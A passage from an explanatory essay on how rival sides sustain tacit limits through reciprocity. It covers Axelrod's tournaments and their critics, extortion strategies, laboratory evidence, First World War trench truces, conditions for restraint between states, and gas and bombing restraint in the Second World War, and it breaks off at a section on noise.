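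Suppose A cheats in every third round and B never cheats. A averages about 3.7 points a round and B averages 2. B would prefer a fairer arrangement, but it still does better than the 1 point a round it would get if both sides always cheated. If both sides expect any departure from the pattern to end all restraint, a patient B will accept the pattern.

Mutual cheating can also last indefinitely, however much the adversaries value the future. Reciprocity can therefore hold a limit in place, but it does not determine which limit the adversaries adopt, whereas a focal point can. In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin called the theory of repeated games "somewhat disappointing" because of this lack of sharp predictions.

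Axelrod did suggest how restraint could begin among players who all cheat. At δ = 0.9, two such players get 10 points each from their whole match. A newcomer playing tit for tat gets 9 from a match with one of them, but 30 from a match with another newcomer like itself. If p is the share of its matches that it plays with other newcomers, it does better than the cheats when

30p + 9(1 − p) > 10,

which means that p has to exceed 1/21, or about 5 per cent. This argument needs a population in which the newcomers can find each other. Two rival states have only each other, so one of them has to hold back first without knowing whether the other will respond.

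### How much the tournaments prove

In a review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the economist Ken Binmore complained that admirers credited Axelrod with discovering what the folk theorem had established decades earlier. He thought Axelrod's real contribution was to ask which of the many possible equilibria evolution would select.

Axelrod had simulated this by letting each program's share of the field grow or shrink with its score. After 1,000 generations, tit for tat was the most common program. But when the researcher Linster repeated the simulation, tit for tat made up little more than a sixth of the survivors. Axelrod had also tried six variations of the second tournament, and tit for tat won five of them. When Linster varied the starting mix much more thoroughly, tit for tat did best only about a quarter of the time. When he started with 26 very simple strategies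 instead, permanent punishment usually ended up with more than half the field. This counts against Axelrod's claim that a successful strategy has to forgive.

Binmore also doubted that a successful strategy must never cheat first. Axelrod believed that exploiters eventually wipe out the strategies they live off and then fail themselves. Harrington, a program that finished eighth in his second tournament, did this: it spread for about 200 generations and then died out along with the programs it exploited. Binmore replied that some strategies cheat first but do not depend on victims. "Tat for tit" cheats until the other side cheats too, then holds back until the other side cheats again. Two players using it both cheat once and then hold back for good. In long simulations by Probst, strategies that cheated first eventually displaced those like tit for tat. This may describe adversaries better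 than Axelrod's account does, since they often test each other before they settle into restraint.

The result also depended on which programs had entered. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs running again, and tit for tat still won, but they concluded that the original field had especially favoured it. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a much larger tournament of 176 strategies, in which tit for tat never came first in 50,000 runs.

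*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the first tournament and concluded that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and the definition of success. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit for tat.) The definition of success matters especially for rival states. Tit for tat can have the highest average score, but it can never outscore its opponent in a match. Axelrod argued that players should care about their own score, not about beating the other side. He acknowledged that if they care only about their relative score, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma and always cheating is the best strategy, however long the game lasts. Two governments that each want above all to stay ahead of the other may be close to this position.

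Arnold, in *Explaining Altruism*, complains more broadly that researchers have successfully applied hardly any of the many such simulations to real behaviour. These criticisms are good reasons not to treat tit for tat as a recipe for governments, but they do not affect the two thresholds, which follow from the payoffs and δ alone. Binmore himself accepted that a strategy has to retaliate to succeed between two players, though he added that in a larger group someone other than the victim can do the punishing.

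### Can one side extort the other?

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, a 2012 paper by the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson, describes a different problem. It shows that one player can force the other to accept an unequal share of the gains from restraint.

Suppose A chooses at random in each round, with odds that depend on the previous round. It holds back with probability 11/13 if both held back, 1/2 if only B cheated, and 7/26 if only A cheated. If both cheated, it never holds back. Over a long game, A's average gain above the 1 point from mutual cheating will be three times B's, whatever B does. B does best by holding back in every round. A then holds back in 7 rounds out of 11 on average and scores about 3.7 points per round, while B scores about 1.9. B can punish A by cheating, but it then gives up its own smaller gain.

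Later work made extortion look less powerful. Two extortioners who meet soon cheat each other in the same round, and after that neither ever holds back. *Evolutionary instability of zero-determinant strategies demonstrates that winning is not everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) showed that extortion therefore tends not to last in an evolving population. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reported an experiment in which people played against extortionate or more generous computer programs. The extortionate programs outscored the people they played, but they earned less in the end than the generous programs, because people often refused to cooperate fully with them even though refusing cost money.

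The result about populations is little comfort to a state with a single stronger rival. The experiment is more relevant, because a government may also accept a loss to avoid giving in to extortion.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can't make people play forever, so they let chance decide after each round whether the game continues. The probability of another round serves as δ. Dal Bó compared these games with games of a fixed length in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*. A greater chance of future rounds significantly reduced cheating, and the effect was close to what the theory predicted. People cooperated in fewer than one choice in ten when there was no second round, and in nearly four in ten when the chance of another round was 3/4.

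In a later experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette varied both δ and the reward for mutual restraint. They set δ at 0.5 or 0.75 and R at 32, 40 or 48, while T stayed at 50, P at 25 and S at 12. By the formula for permanent punishment, restraint needed a δ of at least 0.72 when R was 32, 0.40 when R was 40 and 0.08 when R was 48.

With the lowest reward and δ at 1/2, restraint could not be an equilibrium. People held back in only about a tenth of their choices overall, and did so less as they gained experience. With the highest reward and δ at 3/4, they held back about three quarters of the time. But restraint was not always common when theory allowed it. With the lowest reward and δ at 3/4, it was just possible in theory, and people held back only about a fifth of the time.

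Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled data from many experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* and found the same pattern. Restraint was more common where it could be an equilibrium, but very common only where it was worth trying despite considerable doubt about whether the other player would also show restraint.

Under the usual payoffs, A's doubt about B affects whether A should hold back. Suppose A must choose between permanent punishment and always cheating, and thinks B has chosen one of the two. If B always cheats, A loses 1 point by holding back in the first round. If B has chosen permanent punishment, A's gain from choosing it too depends on δ.

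| δ | A's gain if B is willing to hold back | A's loss if B always cheats | How likely A must think it that B is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 20 per cent |
| 0.9 | 16 | 1 | 6 per cent |

When δ is only just above 1/2, holding back is worthwhile for A only if it is almost sure that B will too. When δ is 0.9, holding back is worth trying even if B will probably cheat. The strategies people use in these experiments fit the idea that holding back depends on trust, since most of their behaviour matches always cheating, tit for tat or permanent punishment.

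Evidence about governments is harder to get. Axelrod cites Paul Huth's study of 58 attempts between 1885 and 1983 to deter an immediate military threat. Defenders who matched the other side's military moves were 33 per cent more likely to succeed than those who did less or went further. Governments chose when to match, so matching may not explain the whole difference. The other side's moves were mostly troop movements and other preparations that the defender could see. Players in the tournaments and laboratory games also learned after every round exactly what the other side had done.

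## What happened in the trenches of the First World War?

In parts of the Western Front, soldiers on both sides largely stopped trying to hurt each other, although their commanders wanted them to fight. Axelrod made this "live-and-let-live system" the main historical example of his theory of reciprocity. The opposing trenches lay 100 to 400 yards apart, neither side could advance far, and soldiers could usually tell at once whether the men opposite had broken a truce.

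Most of the evidence comes from *Trench Warfare 1914–1918*, a 1980 book by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth. He used diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, averaging more than three sources per division, and some French and German material. Axelrod relied on the book for his history and quotations. According to Pan Macmillan's summary of the book, soldiers spent 90 per cent of their combat time in small-scale fighting, which often left them choices that a large battle did not.

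### How the quiet began

The war's first months were mobile and very bloody. When the lines settled, some of the earliest truces began at mealtimes. In November 1914, a British non-commissioned officer noticed things went quiet each night after dark, when his unit fetched its rations. He supposed the Germans were doing the same. Within a couple of nights, the ration parties were laughing and talking on their way back. Nobody had proposed a truce, but both sides had to eat, so the hour could serve as a focal point.

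Bad weather had a similar effect. Heavy rain made attacks almost impossible, so the troops stopped shooting, and sometimes they did not start again when the weather improved.

Other early truces were open. Many soldiers mingled with the enemy at Christmas 1914, and in the following months some arranged truces by shouting or signalling. In one sector, both sides kept the hour from eight to nine in the morning for "private business", and snipers did not fire at places marked by a flag. But commanders could easily detect such arrangements. They court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, and spoken truces became rare.

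Tacit truces were harder to suppress. In the summer of 1915, a British soldier noted that it would be easy to shell the road behind the German trenches, which was crowded with ration wagons and water carts. But the Germans would then stop British rations in the same way, so the guns mostly stayed silent. Truces that at first covered a single hour grew longer, and neighbouring units copied them.

### How soldiers kept it going

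Headquarters expected to hear firing, so soldiers fired without doing harm. One British gun hit the same spot at seven every evening, so punctually that a few German soldiers crawled out beforehand to see the shell burst. Elsewhere, German gunners kept so strictly to their times, targets and number of rounds that a British colonel worked out their system within a day or two. He then did things that looked very risky to visiting staff officers, knowing the shelling would stop before he reached the place being shelled.

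Each side also made clear that it could do more harm. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and gunners sometimes fired a few accurate shots for the same purpose.

Soldiers often punished a breach more severely than tit for tat would. One British soldier wrote that his unit rarely used rifle grenades, which could kill eight or nine men in a trench, because the Germans sent back three for every one. If both sides had answered every grenade with three, one grenade would have led to three, then nine, then 27. Axelrod suggests that the exchanges usually died down because the side that had started the trouble did not escalate again, and because many shots missed.

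A truce could last much longer than any one battalion's turn at the front. A battalion of about 1,000 men changed places with another roughly every eight days, which should have made it care less about future relations with the enemy. But the departing men explained the local rules to their successors. One old hand told newcomers that "Mr. Bosche ain't a bad fellow" and would leave them alone if they left him alone.

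Artillery was a weak point in the truces because gunners were further back and had less to fear from retaliation. German infantrymen gave their artillery observers any delicacies they could spare, and British infantrymen told new observers they hoped there would be no trouble. Gunners could also help enforce a truce. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) describes a method that Ashworth found. When enemy guns shelled the infantry, friendly guns shelled the enemy's infantry, who then pressed their own gunners to stop. This worked better than firing at the distant guns.

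Some soldiers came to feel bound by these arrangements. British troops and Germans from Saxony were once standing on their parapets when a German salvo landed. Everyone took cover, and the British began swearing. A German climbed back up, shouted that his side was very sorry and hoped nobody was hurt, and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod concedes that his theory had not allowed for such feelings. He thinks mutual restraint had changed the payoffs, because each side had begun to care what happened to the other.

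### How common the truces were

Axelrod calls the system "endemic", but Ashworth concluded from regimental and other archives that truces existed about a quarter of the time. The figure can only be rough, since units hiding a truce from headquarters had good reason to keep it out of the records.

Reciprocity alone cannot explain why the rest of the front had no truces, because units there also faced each other repeatedly and could have answered restraint with restraint. Ashworth attributes the difference largely to the kind of unit. Elite units had different attitudes and incentives from ordinary ones, and the truces were overwhelmingly between ordinary units. Even between ordinary units, breaches were common, because gunners had less reason to keep a truce and units could not always control their hotheads.

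### How raids ended it

The British, French and German high commands believed that only constant attack would win the war. The Allies also expected Germany to run out of men first, so they could count equal losses as progress. Commanders could make sure soldiers fought in a large battle, because they could see whether the men left their trenches. Between battles, they could not easily tell whether soldiers were shooting to kill or to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no man's land.

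Soldiers could not fake a raid in this way. In a raid, 10 to 200 men attacked an enemy trench with orders to kill or capture the soldiers in it. A successful raid brought back prisoners, and a failed one left casualties, so headquarters could check that it had taken place.

Raids also destroyed the predictability on which the truces depended. The side that had been raided did not know whether more raids would follow, and the raiders expected retaliation but did not know when or where. Headquarters could decide the size of the next raid, so the soldiers could no longer let the fighting die down. Men who had lost comrades also felt a duty to avenge them.

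The British command began raiding to show the French that Britain was doing its share, and it hoped that raids would raise morale and wear down the Germans. It did not set out to end the truces, but many soldiers foresaw that raids would do so. One wrote a story, which Ashworth retells, about a quiet sector where British headquarters orders a raid to obtain a prisoner or a corpse. A British soldier crosses to the German trench with a stray German dog and offers the dog and some money to anyone who will volunteer as a prisoner. The Germans refuse, but give him the body of a man who has just died, on condition that the British bury him decently. Headquarters receives the corpse and a report of a raid that never took place.

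Northcott and Alexandrova point out that most of the front had no truce even before raiding increased. Where truces did exist, raids, tunnelling under enemy trenches, and tensions between front-line troops and others in the same army all disrupted them.

### Was it a prisoner's dilemma?

Axelrod treats the opposing battalions as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He argues that in the short run a battalion did better by shooting to kill, whatever the enemy did, because a weaker enemy would be less dangerous if headquarters later ordered a major battle in that sector. But both battalions preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing.

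The political scientist Joanne Gowa questioned this in a 1986 review of his book, and the statistician Andrew Gelman later reached the same objection independently. In *Methodology as ideology* (2008), Gelman argues that soldiers held back because doing so immediately reduced their own risk. He said in a 2005 lecture, *Mathematical vs. statistical models in social science*, that shooting is risky whether or not the other side shoots. Soldiers therefore had no reason of their own to fight, and commanders had to change their incentives to get them to fight.

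The two accounts rank a unit's four possible outcomes differently.

| Outcome for the unit | Axelrod | Gelman |
|---|---|---|
| **It shoots and the enemy holds back (T)** | Best | Second |
| **Both hold back (R)** | Second | Best |
| **Both shoot (P)** | Third | Worst |
| **It holds back and the enemy shoots (S)** | Worst | Third |

Axelrod ranks the payoffs T > R > P > S. Gelman's argument implies that soldiers prefer R to T and S to P. If they would also rather shoot at a quiet enemy (T) than hold their fire while the enemy shoots (S), the full order is R > T > S > P.

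If Axelrod is right, restraint will develop only between units that expect to keep facing each other and can punish a breach. If Gelman is right, soldiers will hold back from the first day unless someone makes them fight, even if they face no threat of retaliation and will never meet the same enemy again.

Defenders of Axelrod have offered several replies. One, from a reader of Gelman's blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years in my criticism*, was that Gelman had ignored repetition, since in a single encounter a soldier would do better to shoot and go home with money and fame. The answer was that even then a soldier would have no incentive to risk his life by shooting. Repetition matters to Axelrod's argument only if a soldier would gain by shooting in a single encounter, which is the point in dispute.

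A review of Axelrod's book in The New York Review of Books gave a different reason for shooting. It argued that soldiers preferred victory to stalemate, and that a side that shot at a passive enemy would win. That might be true of a whole army, but a battalion that killed a few men on a quiet morning was no nearer to winning the war. Axelrod's reason, that weakening the enemy could make a later battle less deadly, is better. But that benefit was delayed and uncertain, partly because the enemy could replace its losses before the battle. The whole battalion would also share the benefit, while the man who fired took an immediate risk.

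Gelman's account also has difficulties, because it is hard to see why soldiers who simply wanted to avoid risk answered one grenade with three, or took such trouble to show how well they could shoot. They evidently thought that some of the men opposite might attack unless deterred, and elite units, gunners and men under orders all had reasons to attack. Gelman says in a post for Good Authority, a political science site, that he has no special knowledge of the war and used the same secondary source as Axelrod. He and Axelrod disagree about what the soldiers wanted, and Ashworth's evidence does not fully settle the question.

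Northcott and Alexandrova accept that many details fit the prisoner's dilemma, but they reject it as an explanation. They argue that the soldiers already understood reciprocity, and that the model does not explain how truces began or why most of the front had none. This is a strong objection to the model, but it does not show that reciprocity was unimportant, since the soldiers' own words show that they relied on it. Axelrod answers several other criticisms in his memoir, but not this one. He writes that he meant the trenches only as an illustration, picked from a huge number of possible events, and had not expected it to convince many people.

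### Soldiers against headquarters

Pressure from commanders can turn Gelman's game into Axelrod's. Suppose R is worth 3 points to a unit, T 2, S 1 and P 0. Holding back is then 1 point better than shooting, whatever the enemy does. Now suppose headquarters imposes a 5-point penalty on any unit it catches holding back. The table shows each payoff minus the average penalty, if both sides' commanders are equally watchful.

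| Chance that headquarters catches a unit holding back | Both hold back (R) | Shoots alone (T) | Both shoot (P) | Holds back alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 per cent | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 80 per cent | −1 | 2 | 0 | −3 |

If headquarters never catches units holding back, both units hold back without needing any threat from each other. If it catches them 40 per cent of the time, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each unit is tempted to shoot, but reciprocity can restrain both if δ is at least 1/2. At 80 per cent, both units do better by fighting than by holding back together, so they cannot sustain a truce however long they expect to face each other.

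The numbers are invented, but they fit the history better than either account does alone. The penalty is the same in every row, and only the chance of detection changes. Harmless shelling kept that chance low, because the enemy could see where the shells fell while headquarters usually knew only that the guns had fired. Raids raised it, because headquarters could count prisoners and casualties. Restraint therefore lasted longest in the kinds of fighting that headquarters could not check.

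The truces are also weaker evidence about governments than they may seem, because the restraint in these sectors came from soldiers disobeying orders, not from the British or German government. The soldiers wanted to survive, while their commanders wanted to wear down the enemy. Axelrod himself says that at the national level the war was close to zero-sum.

A government that wanted to keep a tacit limit could face the opposite problem if the people acting for it had their own reasons to break the limit. The other government would then have to judge whether a breach was policy or disobedience. The British soldiers on the parapet had to make the same judgement about the Prussian guns, but they had a German's shouted apology to help them.

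## What conditions do rival states need?

Soldiers in the trenches faced the same enemy for months and could see where its shells landed. Rival governments often lack such advantages. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) grouped the circumstances that help states cooperate when no authority stands above them under payoffs, the prospect of future dealings, and the number of players. He added that reciprocity works only if states can recognise a breach and control their own response. Together with Schelling's point that a limit has to stand out, this gives six conditions.

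| Condition | How one would tell that it holds |
|---|---|
| Few and identifiable players | Each state can name everyone able to commit the breach, and can punish one of them without hurting the rest |
| Observability | Victims have usually noticed past breaches, and both sides agreed on what had happened |
| Mutual vulnerability | Each state could suffer badly from the same act, and knows it |
| A future that outweighs any single gain | No single breach would decide the contest or greatly change what is at stake later |
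| A recognisable line | Officials on the two sides, asked separately, would put the limit in the same place |
| Control over those who act for the state | Orders to stop, and orders to retaliate, take effect |

The list assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating and that each is tempted to cheat, but either assumption could be wrong. If at least one state prefers an arms race to arms control, the two have nothing to bargain about, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. If neither state gains by cheating, restraint needs no threat, a situation they call Harmony. Oye repeats the game theorist Harrison Wagner's advice to consider these two simple explanations before more complicated ones. Gelman's account of the trenches describes something close to Harmony.

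### Who is playing, and what they can see

With only two states, the victim of a breach knows whom to punish, and the punishment falls only on the culprit. If twenty states refrain from something that harms all of them and one cheats, the other nineteen may retaliate by cheating too, but each would also harm the eighteen others that had complied. Those states would then have their own grievance, so the punishment can spread the cheating it was meant to stop. Oye's historical example is the alliance system of 1914, in which retaliating against one member amounted to retaliating against all.

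Larger groups are also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future or is too weak at home to keep to any policy, and each state has more rivals to understand. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments had to find their common interest, with the crisis of July 1914, in which many had to.

States can sometimes avoid the problem by punishing only the offender. A government in a trade war can close its market to one country and leave it open to others. A ban on selling military technology is harder to protect, because a single seller who breaks it may give the buyer everything it wanted. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a committee called CoCom, which kept a list of goods that members should not sell to the Soviet Union. The list made clear which sales were breaches, so members did not have to quarrel over other sales.

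Observability requires rivals to interpret each other's actions as well as detect them. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had markedly different views of what would violate the principles they had agreed for détente, the relaxation of tension between them. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an essay by Downs, Rocke and Siverson in the same 1985 collection, examines how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation can slow an arms race when the rivals are uncertain about each other. It lists four sources of uncertainty: deliberate deception, poor intelligence, problems of interpretation, and problems of control. Better satellites would help with poor intelligence, but they can't show what a new missile is for or whether a general had permission to move it.

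### What each side has to lose

A threat to retaliate in kind deters a state only if the same act would hurt it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two powers that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's. A state with no satellites could attack its rival's without fearing the same in return, so the rival would have to threaten something else.

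States can deliberately make themselves more vulnerable. A government that stations troops on an ally's dangerous frontier has more to lose by abandoning the ally, so its promise to stay is more believable. But the ally may then take advantage of how much the government would lose by leaving. Oye sees the same risk for a country that lets its economy specialise for foreign trade, which leaves it more exposed to other countries' tariffs.

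*Explaining Limited Conflicts* (Kilgour and Zagare, 2007) presents a model in which a challenger starts a conflict and the defender can give in, resist at the same level or escalate. In the case most likely to produce a limited conflict, the challenger wrongly expects the defender to give in and meets resistance instead. Mutual vulnerability then keeps the conflict limited, because the challenger expects the defender to match any escalation.

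States must also care enough about future rounds. Oye thought the expectation of future dealings was easy to meet, since most states expect to go on dealing with each other. He worried more about whether each round would leave the stakes of later rounds roughly unchanged. Military budgets usually meet this requirement, because one year's increase alters the balance only a little and the rival can respond the next year. A surprise attack may not, if it destroys the forces that would have retaliated. So even states that expect to be neighbours for centuries can face a choice that resembles a single round.

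Individual leaders may also value the future less than their countries do, for instance in their last term of office. In some games, repetition can do harm. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If they expect to meet again, each may refuse to swerve to build a reputation that will frighten the other next time.

### Where the line runs, and who keeps to it

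Under Kilgour and Zagare's strict definition, a line is recognisable only if both sides have complete and accurate information about whether someone has crossed it, and if crossing it is a substantial escalation. A rule against bombing "too heavily" fails the first requirement.

A game described by Myerson shows how valuable a shared understanding of ownership can be. Two players each decide whether to claim an asset worth 99. A player who claims it alone gets 99, a player who gives way gets nothing, and if both claim it, each loses 1 in the fight. If both understand that the asset belongs to one of them, the owner takes it and the other has no reason to interfere. Without that understanding, and if neither has an advantage, each claims it 99 per cent of the time, and they fight so often that each player's expected payoff is zero.

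Governments also have to control the people who act for them, which commanders on the Western Front often failed to do. Oye points out that governments need this control as much to retaliate as to hold back, because a government that answers like with like has to change its policy whenever the other side does. Arms makers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled its own, and industries that compete with imports resist lower tariffs even when another country has lowered its tariffs first. A government may find it easier to win support at home for a fixed policy than for one that depends on what a foreign rival does.

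Robert Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane concluded in the collection's closing essay that states have done best when they combined reciprocity with international institutions. Institutions can define a breach, share information and direct punishment at the culprit. States that rely on a purely tacit limit don't have this help.

### When a longer future delays agreement

Fearon accepted that a limit is easier to enforce when states expect to deal with each other for longer, but argued that this can also make them slower to agree on one. They usually have several possible deals and disagree about which is best, so each may hold out in the hope that the other will give way.

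In his model, two states both prefer either of two deals to no deal, but each has a different favourite. A state that cares more about the future has more reason to hold out for its favourite, because it will enjoy the better terms for longer. Waiting also costs it less, because a deal next year is worth almost as much as a deal today. If neither side gives way at once, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

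where x − y is the yearly difference between the better and the worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the yearly rate at which both discount the future. A low r corresponds to a δ close to 1. In Fearon's numerical example, x − y is 1 and each state loses 5 a year without a deal, so the wait is 1/(10r) years.

| Yearly discount rate (r) | Average wait for a deal |
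|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 year |
| 5 per cent | 2 years |
| 1 per cent | 10 years |

Trade talks fit this pattern. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions only when the American negotiators' legal authority was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round of the 1980s and 1990s, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. According to Fearon, the work of Downs and colleagues on arms control also describes states that failed to reach an agreement mainly because they could not find acceptable terms.

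Such cases may make enforcement look less important than it is. Governments have little reason to bargain seriously over a deal they expect the other side to break, so the talks that scholars study tend to be those where cheating was already manageable.

Standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement if states can propose any compromise and fully know each other's interests, but long delays can occur when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal. Fearon allows that a focal point might speed up agreement. This matters especially in tacit bargaining, where a state holds out by continuing to do what the limit would forbid. Both sides have less to gain from holding out when they find the same line obvious, but the contest continues if that line clearly favours one of them.

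### When each side wants to stay ahead

A state may refuse a deal that would benefit it because its rival would gain more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that this worry about relative gains blocks much cooperation, since a partner may later become an enemy.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the worry about relative gains is strongest when there are only two states. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can illustrate his point. Suppose each state subtracts from its own payoff some fraction of its rivals' average payoff, and that two states' dealings with each other do not affect the rest. With a single rival and a fraction of one half, mutual restraint is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, mutual cheating is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and cheating alone is still worth 5. The δ needed for the threat of permanent punishment to sustain restraint rises from 0.50 to (5 − 1.5)/(5 − 0.5), or 0.78.

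| Number of states | δ needed if each subtracts half of its rivals' average payoff | δ needed if each subtracts all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | Restraint impossible |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

If there are only two states and they care only about relative gains, they have no common interest, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. When there are other states, two that hold back both gain relative to the rest. A breach is easiest to punish when there are only two states, but that is also when concern about relative gains most hinders cooperation. Adding minor states changes little if the two leading powers compare themselves only with each other.

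Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, asked why a state should care about its rival's gains. In his model, states want only to do well themselves, but one that falls behind may later face an attack. This danger can prevent cooperation if a state could gain more from war than it would lose by fighting. If both sides would lose more than they gained, a rival's larger gain does no harm and cooperation can survive.

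Fearon similarly thought that relative gains block a deal only if one side fears that, however the benefits are split, the other will use its growing strength for military or economic coercion. By this standard, he found little support for Grieco's argument in Grieco's own study of trade talks between the United States and the European Community, where military danger was hardly at issue. Governments may haggle over shares simply because each wants more. Powell's and Fearon's version is more useful because one can check it by asking what a rival could do with its gains. It also implies that states should worry most about anything with direct military use.

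### Poison gas and city bombing, 1939–45

The main European belligerents of the Second World War did not use poison gas against one another on the battlefield on any significant scale. But Germany murdered vast numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps, where the victims could not retaliate with gas. The same governments promised at the start of the war not to bomb civilians, but within a few years they were bombing each other's cities.

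Reciprocity is a good explanation for the difference. Only a few governments had large stocks of gas, which they kept under central control. The limit was no use at all, and army doctors could recognise gas injuries. Each side could also reach the other's troops and cities. In May 1942 Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, announced that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union.

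The limit on bombing was weaker from the start. On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians in unfortified cities, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily that month, but in the west the two sides largely spared each other's cities through the winter. On 10 May 1940 lost German crews bombed the German city of Freiburg, and the German government blamed the enemy. Four days later German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, and the next day the British cabinet allowed raids on industrial targets in the Ruhr. In late August some German aircraft bombed central London, apparently by mistake. British bombers attacked Berlin the following night, and in September Germany began its sustained bombing of London.

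In the Second World War, Britain and Germany were both vulnerable to bombing and could see the damage it did, but they lacked a clear line between permitted and forbidden targets and the control to keep to one. Bombers could lawfully attack factories and railways, but these stood among houses, so the victims could not tell a bomb that had missed a factory from a deliberate attack on homes. Aircrews could not reliably confine their bombs to lawful targets either. A British inquiry in 1941 found that, of the crews who believed they had attacked their target, only about a third had come within five miles of it. In 1942 the British government dropped the distinction and made the morale of German civilians a main target of the bombing.

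Legro explains both outcomes by military culture. Britain's Bomber Command had built its identity around striking the enemy's homeland, while the German air force gave more weight to supporting the army. In his account, these cultures affected how each side treated accidents and ambiguous attacks. Bomber Command was ready to use the stray bombs on London in August 1940 as an excuse to retaliate. The Allies' own mustard gas, released at Bari, killed far more people, but their armies were not looking for such an excuse.

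In Oye's terms, Legro is arguing that gas was close to Harmony and bombing was close to Deadlock. If neither army wanted to use gas, we can learn little about the six conditions from its absence. The last months of the war support him in part. By early 1945 Hitler's government had almost no future to protect, so the threat of later punishment should have mattered little. Germany still had nerve agents but did not use them. However, the Allies could have retaliated immediately against German cities, and the weakened German air force could not easily have delivered the gas.

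Legro's account has a weakness too, because Britain's circumstances also changed. After France fell in June 1940, bombing was almost the only way Britain could attack Germany directly, so even a government with no preference for bombing might have turned to it. The two accounts are also compatible, since military culture helps determine how much a state is tempted to cheat, and the greater the temptation, the stronger the other conditions must be to restrain it.

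### Reciprocity across a century of wars

Two cases from one war can't show how much reciprocity matters in general. In a 2007 article, the political scientist James Morrow looked for reciprocity in the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of opponents, he and his assistants rated how well each side had obeyed the laws of war, on a four-level scale from full compliance to none. They gave separate ratings for matters such as gas, prisoners, civilians and bombing.

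Morrow found that states tended to break the rules more when their opponents did, and that this pattern was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified a treaty also obeyed it better than democracies that had not, but ratification alone made little difference to other governments.

States followed the rules on chemical and biological weapons best and the rules on civilians worst. Morrow attributes the difference to how much control governments have over violations. Governments usually decide whether to use gas, but any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian or a prisoner, and the enemy may then retaliate for an act that nobody ordered.

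These results support reciprocity, but they don't prove it. Opponents' records might match because a bitter war makes both sides cruel, and the ratings depend on what survivors and historians recorded. Morrow also studied written rules, not tacit limits, and reciprocity was strongest where both governments had publicly accepted the same text.

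## What if cheating is hidden, found late or blamed on the wrong state?

A government playing tit for tat responds to an accident, or an act nobody ordered, just as it would to a deliberate breach. The thresholds for reciprocity also assume that each state sees every breach immediately and knows who committed it, which rival governments can rarely count on.

### One mistaken move

Game theorists call random errors in making or reading moves "noise". Suppose State A and State B both play tit for tat, and A breaks the limit by mistake in round 2.

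| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State A** | Holds back | Cheats by mistake | Holds back | Cheats | Holds back |
| **State B** | Holds back | Holds back | Cheats | Holds back | Cheats |
| **Payoffs (A, B)** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

From round 3 they take turns retaliating, as tit for tat and Joss did in Axelrod's first tournament. Each averages 2.5 points instead of 3, although neither wanted to break the limit. The same happens if A holds back in round 2 but B wrongly believes A cheated.

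Only another error can end the alternation. If the state due to retaliate holds back by mistake, both return to holding back. If the state due to hold back cheats by mistake, both cheat in every round until one errs again. These two errors are equally likely.

Over a long game, the two states therefore move between phases of mutual restraint, alternating reprisals and mutual cheating. Each phase lasts equally long on average, because it ends when either state next makes an error. Every second phase is one of alternating reprisals, so reprisals fill half of all rounds, while mutual restraint and mutual cheating fill a quarter each. Each state holds back only half the time and averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if each chose its moves by tossing a coin.

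Rarer errors make the phases longer without changing these shares, but longer phases matter to a state that discounts the future. If one move in 1,000 goes wrong, the first phase of restraint lasts about 500 rounds on average, and a state with a δ of 0.9 gives almost no weight to rounds that far away.

### Forgiving a breach, or accepting punishment for it

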